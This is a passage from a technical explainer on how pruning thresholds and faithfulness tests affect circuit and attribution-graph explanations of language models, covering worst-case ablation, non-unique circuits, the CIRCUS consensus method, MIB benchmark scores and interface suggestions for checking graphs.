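After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Pruning with the all-off test leaves six parts in two pathways. One pathway starts at "princess", where two parts in the first layer detect that the word is female, and two attention parts in the last layer carry this information to "lost". The other starts at "lost", where two parts in the third layer respond to verbs and make a pronoun more likely. A reader could easily take these two pathways for the full explanation.

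Pruning with the worst-case test, combined with random values of r, leaves 150 parts. The two graphs give "her" these probabilities:

| Parts outside the graph | 6-part graph | 150-part graph |
|---|---|---|
| All off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| On at random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| On in the most damaging combination found | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six parts promote "her" but don't suppress the pathways that would predict other words. The all-off test can't detect this, because it switches off those pathways too.

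For example, a made-up model can output only two words, "her" and "his". One part raises the score of "her" by 2 points. Another part, the booster, raises the score of "his" by 5, and a suppressor lowers it by 5. The probability of "her" depends on the difference between the two scores.

| Parts that are on | "her" | "his" | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three (the full model) | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
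| Promoter only | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Promoter and booster | 2 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Promoter and suppressor | 2 | −5 | 0.999 |

With the all-off test, the program can drop both the booster and the suppressor, since they cancel out. The remaining graph has one part and exactly the right output, but it doesn't show that the model has to suppress "his". With the worst-case test, the program has to keep the suppressor, because without it the booster alone could ruin the prediction. It can still drop the booster, which leaves a graph that is more confident than the full model. This is probably why the 150-part graph gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when everything else is off.

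Random strengths are also a weak test, because boosters and suppressors still roughly cancel when each is about half on. When Bushnaq and colleagues pruned with random strengths alone, they were left with 14 parts, and the probability again fell below 0.0005 in the worst case.

The six-part graph gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, a warning sign that is visible without the worst-case test. It means that the missing parts lower that probability on balance. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes the same effect in a different small model, where a circuit can outscore the full model if the neurons outside it are suppressive overall. But a matching score doesn't prove that nothing is missing, since the promoter in the made-up model matches the full model exactly.

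The contrast between six parts and 150 somewhat overstates the effect of the test. Bushnaq and colleagues also set the penalty on importance about 11 times higher for the small graph, which would have made it smaller anyway.

### A layer that seemed not to matter

The comparison is fairer in their other case, where the penalty for the small graph is only twice that for the large one. The prompt is the mathematical fragment "< u , v >", and the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". Pruning left 14 parts with the all-off test and 158 with the worst-case test.

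The researchers then removed the parts through which the second layer's attention writes its output at "v". In the full model, this cut the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, so the layer matters. When they removed the same parts from the 158-part graph, the probability fell to 0.021 in the worst-case test but stayed at about 1.000 in the all-off test.

A researcher who relied on the all-off test would have concluded that this layer was irrelevant. This result is the most convincing from the two cases, because the evidence that the layer matters comes from the full model and doesn't depend on accepting the worst-case test.

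### What the six parts get right

The six-part graph shows some of the model's real mechanism. Its parts correspond almost exactly to those with the strongest connections in the two main pathways of the 150-part graph. One of them is the attention part that writes the female signal at "lost". When Bushnaq and colleagues removed it from the full model, the model's top prediction changed to "his".

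The six parts also work on a prompt that was not used to choose them. For "The lady lost her crown", they give "her" a probability of 0.895 with everything else off, but this falls to 0.275 when the other parts run at random strengths.

The researchers repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown" and again found six parts that were enough to produce "his". When they ran the princess prompt with only those six parts, the model still predicted "his". They suggest that "his" is the default unless something contradicts it. If so, an explanation of "her" has to include how the model overrides that default, which a graph containing only reasons for "her" would leave out.

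The six-part graph is therefore evidence that these parts can produce "her" and that at least some of them do so in the full model, but not that the other parts are unimportant. Even the 150-part graph is not a full explanation. Its edges show how strongly one part influenced another on this prompt, but not how the second part would respond if the first changed, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

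### Is the worst-case test too strict?

Bushnaq and colleagues think that if the search were unlimited, the test would reject a graph for leaving out parts that the model doesn't meaningfully use. A model can store many more circuits than it uses on any one prompt, and the unused ones each add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 unused parts each raise or lower the score of "his" by 0.01, at random. Together they typically shift it by about 0.3, which hardly matters. But a search that keeps only the 500 or so that raise the score can add 5 points, enough to change the prediction.

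They limit the search in two ways to prevent this. The search controls only the parts that seemed active on the prompt, while the others get random strengths, and it has only four steps to find a damaging combination. A longer search can find much more damaging ones. When they tested their split of the whole model, a standard measure of how far its predictions had moved from the original rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25.3 after 160. So "the worst case" means the worst that a short search found, and the length of that search is another setting someone has to choose.

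Dropping the worst-case test altogether would allow explanations that reveal nothing about the model. For example, someone could invent a separate set of weights for every text in the training data, each designed to output the right words for that text. Every set would pass the all-off test on its own text. The worst-case test excludes these sets because they would interfere with one another when switched back on.

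Bushnaq and colleagues admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how strict the test should be. They suggest basing it on the changes people will want to make to the model, such as removing its knowledge of biology. For the princess graph, strictness alone seems unlikely to explain the failure. The same four-step search reduced the 150-part graph only to 0.443, although the search had more dropped parts to exploit in the six-part graph.

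### Models built to be pruned

Some researchers train models whose circuits should be small to begin with. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues force most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They train the models on Python code and prune them for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string.

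For each task, an optimiser searches for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. It freezes each removed node at its average activity instead of setting it to zero. The circuits are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

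Gao and colleagues also remove each circuit from the full model and find that performance on the task collapses. This shows that the circuit is necessary, but not that it is complete. In the made-up model above, the promoter alone is sufficient, and removing it reduces the probability of "her" from 0.88 to 0.5, yet the explanation still omits the suppressor.

Their better evidence comes from predictions about the full model. One circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a fixed level. Suppose that level is 0.15:

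| Text so far | Average | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple list, 1 open bracket in 10 tokens | 0.10 | One bracket, correct |
| Nested list, 2 in 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, correct |
| Long nested list, 2 in 40 | 0.05 | One bracket, wrong |
| Simple list after a comment with 2 stray brackets, 3 in 12 | 0.25 | Two brackets, wrong |

These numbers are invented, but the full model did make both kinds of mistake, and ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on the long lists. A circuit that just happened to give the right answers in the pruned model would be unlikely to predict how the full model fails.

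Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant node's activity with values it takes on other texts, and under that test their circuits are not fully faithful to the model. They argue that unnatural activity should harm performance much more often than help it, so their method is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.

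That argument would be stronger if the nodes to remove were chosen at random, but an optimiser selects the removals that help. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results on small models trained on children's stories, and then pruned for a nonsense task. The model had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when", and the same sentence about a boy with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right nonsense word with more than 95% probability, compared with about 10 nodes for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she". Children's stories would not have taught the full model the nonsense rule, so pruning had assembled the circuit from pieces with other purposes, much as a threshold can create hubs in random data.

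Drori also found nodes that changed their role. In one pruned circuit, a node detected questions, but its activity in the full model didn't distinguish questions from other sentences.

Another of Drori's experiments used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first person, but when the two people are of opposite sexes, a circuit can also get it right with a shortcut, by choosing the pronoun for the sex opposite to the second person's. The full model was right on 89% of opposite-sex pairs and 81% of same-sex pairs, so it can't have relied on this shortcut. Drori pruned the model 100 times using only opposite-sex pairs and kept the 77 circuits that did well. Many of them failed almost completely on same-sex pairs, so pruning had found the shortcut instead of the method the model used.

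This evidence comes from two-layer models. Drori set removed nodes to zero because that gave smaller circuits, but he now thinks that freezing them at their average values might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun.

### More than one circuit can pass

If several different circuits pass the same tests, passing can't show that any one of them is the mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues checked how often this happens in networks small enough to try every possible circuit (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). One network had two layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this in several ways, such as checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

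They found 85 circuits in this network that gave perfect answers on their own. On average, each could be read as a sequence of logical steps in 536 different ways. The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in those with five. Choosing the simplest circuit still didn't leave a single explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, which is some reason to hope that the problem is milder in models that have to use their capacity efficiently.

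Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2 on the task of working out whether John or Mary receives the milk. They found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. Each gets every answer right with all other edges set to zero. When they removed either circuit, the rest of the model chose the right name about 46% of the time, no better than guessing.

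This last result is odd if both circuits are complete mechanisms. Removing the first leaves 93% of the second in place, along with the rest of the model, yet the task still fails. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the other edges interfere with the second circuit when they are on, which would be another case of the princess problem.

Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one of many valid ways to do the task, and that none should count as *the* mechanism. Models may do the same task in several ways at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that some models run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel. In *Sparse Transformer*, some small circuits reproduced a prediction, but removing them left much of the predicted word's probability intact, which suggests that other pathways supported the same word. However, the all-off test can't distinguish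 duplicates from different fragments of one larger mechanism.

A circuit can also be necessary for a task without being specific to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that removing a circuit made of whole model components hurt performance on an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. The circuits consisted largely of the same perceptron blocks, which many tasks need. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific, but few of the same neurons appeared across different examples of a task.

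### What carries over to attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues' pruning program uses an influence threshold. It doesn't test different subgraphs to see which gives the right word, so it can't select for removals whose effects happen to cancel out. For roughly this reason, Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than the circuits he studied, though he adds that someone should check.

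An influence threshold can still hide suppressors, though for a different reason. It weights each candidate output by its probability, so if the model holds "his" down to 2%, a feature that accounts for half of the input to "his" gains only about 0.01 of influence from that contribution. The better a feature suppresses a rival word, the less probable that word becomes and the lower the feature ranks. If the rival drops off the list of candidate outputs, the feature gains no influence from suppressing it. The graph of a confident prediction may therefore show mostly what supports the winning word, as the six-part graph does.

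The two kinds of pruning are also combined when a researcher picks a handful of features from an attribution graph and switches off the rest to see whether the model still produces the same output. This is the all-off test, and passing it is no stronger evidence here than it was in the princess example. Steering, as in Hanna and colleagues' experiment with Texas and California, avoids this weakness because the rest of the model stays on.

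Some errors arise before pruning. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with known circuits to test cross-layer transcoder features, the kind Ameisen and colleagues prefer. These features can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations with the same results. A graph built from such features would show the wrong steps at every pruning threshold.

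## How can a reader check that a finding does not depend on the threshold?

A reader can prune the graph again at other thresholds and look for the finding there, since a finding that appears at only one threshold may be a product of that threshold. CIRCUS, the 2026 method mentioned earlier, automates this. People who build circuit benchmarks instead score circuits of many sizes and combine the results. Neither approach is enough to establish that a path matters in the model, so the reader also has to change something in the model and observe the effect.

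### One graph, many settings

Once an attribution graph exists, a program can prune it many times at almost no extra cost. CIRCUS works as follows:

1. Build the attribution graph once.
2. Prune it under several settings, each of which combines a node threshold with an edge threshold.
3. Give each edge a stability score, which is the share of settings that keep it.
4. Sort the edges into core edges, which every setting keeps; contingent edges, which only some settings keep but which have a lot of influence; and noise, which few settings keep and which has little influence.

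The core edges make up the "consensus" circuit. A reader can examine the contingent edges separately as possible alternative routes to the same output.

The first version of the paper used three threshold settings, which were nested from strict to lenient, so any edge that survived the strictest setting also survived the other two. In its main example, on Gemma-2-2B, 25,478 edges survived at least one setting and 625 survived all three. Those 625 edges were just the graph from the strictest setting, which kept 60% of the influence for nodes and 95% for edges, so their survival doesn't show that they are independent of the threshold.

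The paper's figures fit this. The two more lenient settings had 6,917 edges in common. If sets of 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges are nested, the pairs share 2.5%, 9% and 27% of their combined edges, or 13% on average. The paper reports the same range and mean. The settings put the same edges first and differed only in how many they kept, although the paper interprets the overlaps as strong disagreement.

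With nested settings, a stability score is a coarse version of the influence ranking, and the consensus still depends on a threshold. In the paper, the consensus grew from 625 edges to 887 with another three settings, the strictest of which kept 65% of the node influence and 94% of the edge influence. The 625-edge consensus retained 0.78 of the influence, against 0.73 for the 625 most influential edges. Because the settings are nested, this comparison shows that pruning nodes before edges works better than ranking edges alone, but it is not evidence for combining several settings.

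The sorting has problems too. The 625 core edges had 47% of the influence of all surviving edges, and 6,214 contingent edges had another 45%, so a reader who looks only at the core edges misses nearly as much influence as they see. The paper also counts no edges as noise, which leaves more than 18,000 edges outside all three groups.

### Settings that pull in different directions

The revised paper proves that the consensus of nested settings is always the strictest setting. It then crosses the node and edge thresholds, so that one setting can be stricter about nodes while another is stricter about edges. An invented example with three edges shows the difference, using fixed thresholds instead of shares of the total for simplicity.

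| Edge | Influence of its source node | Score of the edge | Nodes from 0.10, edges from 0.005 | Nodes from 0.02, edges from 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong edge from an important node | 0.40 | 0.30 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| One of many weak edges from an important node | 0.30 | 0.01 | Keeps it | Removes it |
| The only edge from a minor node | 0.05 | 0.05 | Removes it | Keeps it |

Each setting keeps two edges, but only one edge is kept by both. The consensus now differs from both graphs, so it gives the reader information that neither graph gives alone. In the revision, the consensus matched a single setting in only 8 of 50 prompts on Gemma.

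CIRCUS replaces a threshold on influence with a threshold on stability, so someone still has to decide how stable an edge must be. An appendix to the first version combined five node thresholds with five edge thresholds, giving 25 settings. Across these settings, 180 edges appeared in all 25 graphs, 1,588 in at least half, and 8,178 in at least a fifth. Requiring full agreement therefore gives a graph with about a ninth as many edges as requiring agreement from at least half the settings. The result also depends on which settings are compared.

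The two versions define "influence retained" differently, so their figures for it can't be compared. Both versions also sometimes call the strictest setting the loosest. In the first version, for example, dropping the "loosest" setting raises the consensus from 625 edges to 6,917, which can happen only if that setting was the strictest.

### Stable edges that may not matter

The best evidence that the consensus affects the model's output comes from a patching test on 20 prompts. The test set random parts of the model's internal state to zero, then restored the original state at a limited number of places, each one token at one layer, and measured how far the score of the right answer recovered. The mean recovery was 19.4 for places in the consensus, 6.8 for random places and 1.6 for matched places. The consensus did better than the random places on 18 prompts and better than the matched places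 on 17.

The gap is large, but the test is about places, not edges. Restoring a place brings back everything the model computed there, including features that CIRCUS left out. The result also depended on the kind of damage. When the experiment replaced the activity at half of the places with activity from another prompt, the mean recoveries were 7.3, 3.5 and 0.4, and the consensus did better than random places on only 12 of 20 prompts. In a separate ablation test, removing the consensus places lowered the right answer's score by 22.2, hardly more than the 20.1 for random places.

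The evidence for single edges is weak. The paper reports a correlation of only 0.29 between an edge's stability and the total influence lost when that edge is removed from the graph. Three settings allow only three stability scores, which limits how high the correlation can go. Still, the test was an easy one because it measured the effect in the graph, not in the model.

The revision also compared the consensus with the best single setting for each prompt, and the single setting did better on 44 of 50 prompts. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the best setting was picked using the results and a reader wouldn't know beforehand which one to use. It still shows that the consensus is a cautious choice and usually not the most accurate one.

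An important edge can easily have a low stability score. In the earlier example of features that share a job, token T reaches the output through M1, M2 and M3 and then F, while token U reaches it through G. If we prune only the nodes of that graph, at thresholds of 60%, 80% and 95%, we get these stability scores.

| Edges | Share of the output's input | Settings that keep them | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
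| F to the output | 60% | All three | 1 |
| U to G to the output | 40% | 80% and 95% | 0.67 |
| T to F through M1 and M2 | 40% | 95% only | 0.33 |
| T to F through M3 | 20% | None | 0 |

The route from T carries more than the route from U, but the edges in the middle of T's route have much lower stability scores because that part is split across three features. A reader who kept only edges with a stability of at least 0.5 would see all of the weaker route, from U, and only the end of the stronger route, from T.

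A stable edge can still be wrong. Every setting prunes the same graph, so an error in that graph, such as two steps shown as one, can remain at every setting. Combining many thresholds also didn't remove the misleading difference in the brain scans.

### Scoring circuits of every size

Comparing two methods for finding circuits raises a related problem, because one method may do better with small circuits and the other with large ones. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark designed so that the ranking of methods doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and four tasks: the puzzle about John and Mary, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

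Each prompt comes with a counterfactual prompt, which is similar but usually has a different right answer. To test a circuit, the program runs the model on the original prompt but gives every edge outside the circuit the value it would have on the counterfactual one. It then calculates the circuit's faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the counterfactual answer. The empty circuit is the model with everything replaced. Suppose m is 4 for the full model, −2 for the empty circuit and 2.5 for the circuit being tested. The tested circuit then recovers 4.5 of the 6 points between the empty circuit and the full model, so its faithfulness is 0.75.

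The method being tested ranks all the edges, and the program builds circuits of ten sizes, from the top 0.1% of edges to all of them. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against size and summarise the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best.

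CPR and CMD differ when a circuit leaves out suppressors. As with the graph for "The princess lost her crown", such a circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. If its faithfulness is 1.5, it adds 1.5 to the CPR calculation, where a perfect copy of the model would add 1. In the CMD calculation, it counts as 0.5 away from the model. CPR is therefore suited to finding the parts that help with a task. CMD is suited to checking whether the circuit behaves like the model, so it is usually the better score for a reader who wants an explanation of the model.

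CMD scores in the benchmark depended heavily on the ranking method. Random rankings scored 0.68 to 0.75, while the best method overall, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, scored 0.00 to 0.22. A slower method measures each edge's effect exactly by replacing one edge at a time. It scored 0.02 on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 but 0.49 on the same task in a small Qwen model. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, which may partly explain the worse score. They also point out that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together.

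They also trained a model with a known circuit, which allows a check that needs no threshold. Each method is scored by the chance that it ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. The gradient method scored 0.71 and a variant of it scored 0.81, but the exact method scored only 0.28, so it tended to rank the true edges below the others.

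The benchmark has one of the weaknesses of the all-off test, because it replaces everything outside the circuit at once. It doesn't search for damaging combinations of the dropped parts, although Bushnaq and colleagues do. But its replacement values, unlike zeros, come from a real prompt.

### Why the area can mislead

Combining all sizes into one number also requires a choice, namely how much each size should count. Two invented methods illustrate this.

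| Share of edges in the circuit | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average on an ordinary scale | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Average on a logarithmic scale | 0.82 | 0.73 |

On an ordinary scale, the range from 50% to 100% counts for about half of the average and the range from 1% to 10% for less than a tenth, so method B has the better average. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 1% to 10% counts for half, so method A has the better average. A person who can read only small circuits would want method A.

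Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of CPR in *Matryoshka Attribution*. They note that a random ranking gets about 0.25 only because faithfulness has to rise from about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the edges to all of them. They also object that faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can hide poor ones at others.

Their own method learns a single ranking of parts. At each training step, the program picks a circuit size at random, keeps roughly that many of the top-ranked parts, replaces the rest with their counterfactual values, and adjusts the ranking to favour the right answer. Because every circuit is drawn from the same ranking, each one contains all the smaller ones. Changing the threshold therefore only adds parts or only removes them.

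As of September 2026, this method was first on the benchmark's official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits moved the preference towards the right answer more than five times as far as the full model did. The method is very good at finding parts that support the answer, but the score, taken alone, suggests that the circuits don't behave like the model.

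Arora and colleagues propose a score called compactness, which is the share of prompts where the circuit ranks the right answer higher, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. This score changes the ranking of methods. For circuits made of edges, the default version of their method averaged 0.83 on the validation prompts, below the 0.93 of the gradient method that had done best in the original benchmark. Picking smaller sizes more often in training raised their method's average to about 0.92. Because a method can lead on one summary of all sizes and fall behind an older method on another, a reader has reason to ask for the whole curve of results by size.

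Some methods learn a separate circuit for each size, so the larger circuits need not contain the smaller ones. Arora and colleagues measured how much of each smaller circuit also appeared in the larger ones, and found 97% on average for one such method and 90% for another. This is better evidence of stability than the 625 edges from CIRCUS, because these circuits could have overlapped less. The lowest average for any task and model was 80%, for Llama on multiple-choice questions, so on average up to a fifth of a small circuit may be missing from a larger one.

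The choice of pruning method seems to matter most for feature circuits small enough for people to read. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compares methods on circuits of up to 800 features and finds that the better ones no longer differ from about 400 features. Another method in the comparison, which switches off one feature at a time, found a measurable effect for only 185 features on average in Gemma-2-2B. The others had backups or did too little, so the method ranked them at random. Loosening the threshold beyond that point therefore adds features by chance. A tool could easily mark where the random ranking begins.

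Researchers can also check stability by changing the prompts instead of the threshold. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. To find edges that help on some prompts and hurt on others, one entrant repeatedly resampled the training prompts, recalculated each edge's score, and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. The resulting CMD was at most 0.08 on eight of the nine combinations of task and model entered. On the ninth, multiple-choice questions in Llama, it was 0.45, much worse than the standard methods. The entrant also changed two other parts of the edge selection, so we can't tell how much the resampling contributed. Still, resampling can expose an edge that depends on a few unusual prompts, which changing the threshold on a single graph can't do.

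### What a tool can show next to the graph

Most readers of an attribution graph won't run a benchmark, but the interface could give them some of the same information. Van Ham and Perer's browser for court rulings prints the number of neighbours on each node. In an attribution graph, that number alone would be less useful, since most hidden neighbours contribute almost nothing. The interface that Hanna and colleagues describe lists a node's strongest inputs, and it could add a final line giving the number of hidden inputs and their total weight.

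That line should show positive and negative weights separately. If the hidden inputs to a feature are +5 and −5, their sum is 0, and a reader would wrongly conclude that pruning had removed nothing important.

The tool could also draw the removed influence as its own node, since the completeness score that Ameisen and colleagues use doesn't show where the gaps are. In the example with M1, M2 and M3, a node labelled "removed by pruning", with an edge that accounts for all of F's input, would make the break obvious. It should look different from an ordinary error node, because loosening the threshold can recover pruned nodes but not what the features failed to capture. Mazur and colleagues do a similar check for their image generator, measuring how well the sums in the graph balance before and after pruning.

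Side-by-side views at different thresholds would also help, particularly if the tool coloured each edge by the strictest threshold that keeps it. Ameisen and colleagues' four versions of the acronym graph are a simple example. A chart on the threshold slider, like those on scented widgets, could show how many nodes lie close to the current setting.

Whether to loosen or tighten the threshold depends on the claim. Hanna and colleagues' graph for "Austin" uses a node threshold of 60%, and a path visible at 60% will almost always still be there at 95%, so loosening the threshold is a weak test of whether the path exists. Loosening can, however, cast doubt on a claim that this is the only path, or that the model has no features for some rival answer. A reader can find out how prominent a path is by tightening the threshold and noting when the path breaks.

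A feature can rank low because it suppresses an answer so well, and no reasonable threshold will then restore it to the graph. Hanna and colleagues' library lets the user get around this by building a graph for the difference between two answers' scores, such as "her" minus "his", instead of for each likely answer. A feature that lowers the score of "his" then counts in full, however unlikely "his" has become.

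### Testing the path itself

The strongest check is to intervene on the claimed path in the full model, with the parts that pruning removed still running. After an intervention, Hanna and colleagues' library returns the new activity of all the other features and the new output scores. It works on any prompt, even one without a graph.

Suppose a reader thinks that the model in the "Austin" example goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A reasonable test would have these steps:

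1. Before running anything, write down what should happen at each step of the path, including which features should become weaker.
2. Switch off the Texas features and check whether the later features on the path change as predicted, as well as the final answer.
3. Do the same with features of similar influence that are not on the path.
4. Do the same with a few features just below the pruning threshold.

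Step 2 checks the middle of the path because the answer could change for many reasons. If "Austin" becomes less likely but the later features on the path don't change, the Texas features are affecting the answer through some other route. Step 3 checks whether the model is so fragile that switching off almost anything would change the answer. Step 4 tests the threshold directly. If the features that the program removed have as much effect as those it kept, the threshold was arbitrary and the drawing needs to include more features.

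The reader can then test the same path on related prompts. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does this by replacing Dallas and Texas with Oakland and California, and describes its results as exploratory. A path that works for only one city may still be real, but it is weak evidence for a general claim about how the model finds capitals.

Ameisen and colleagues report that the effects of such interventions generally agreed with their graphs in direction, with some exceptions. A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one. If switching off the Texas features doesn't change the answer, the path may be irrelevant, or other features may have compensated, as in Conmy and colleagues' toy model with two interchangeable heads. Switching off the path and the suspected backup together can separate the two cases, but the reader must first find the backup, which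 may well be among the nodes that pruning removed.
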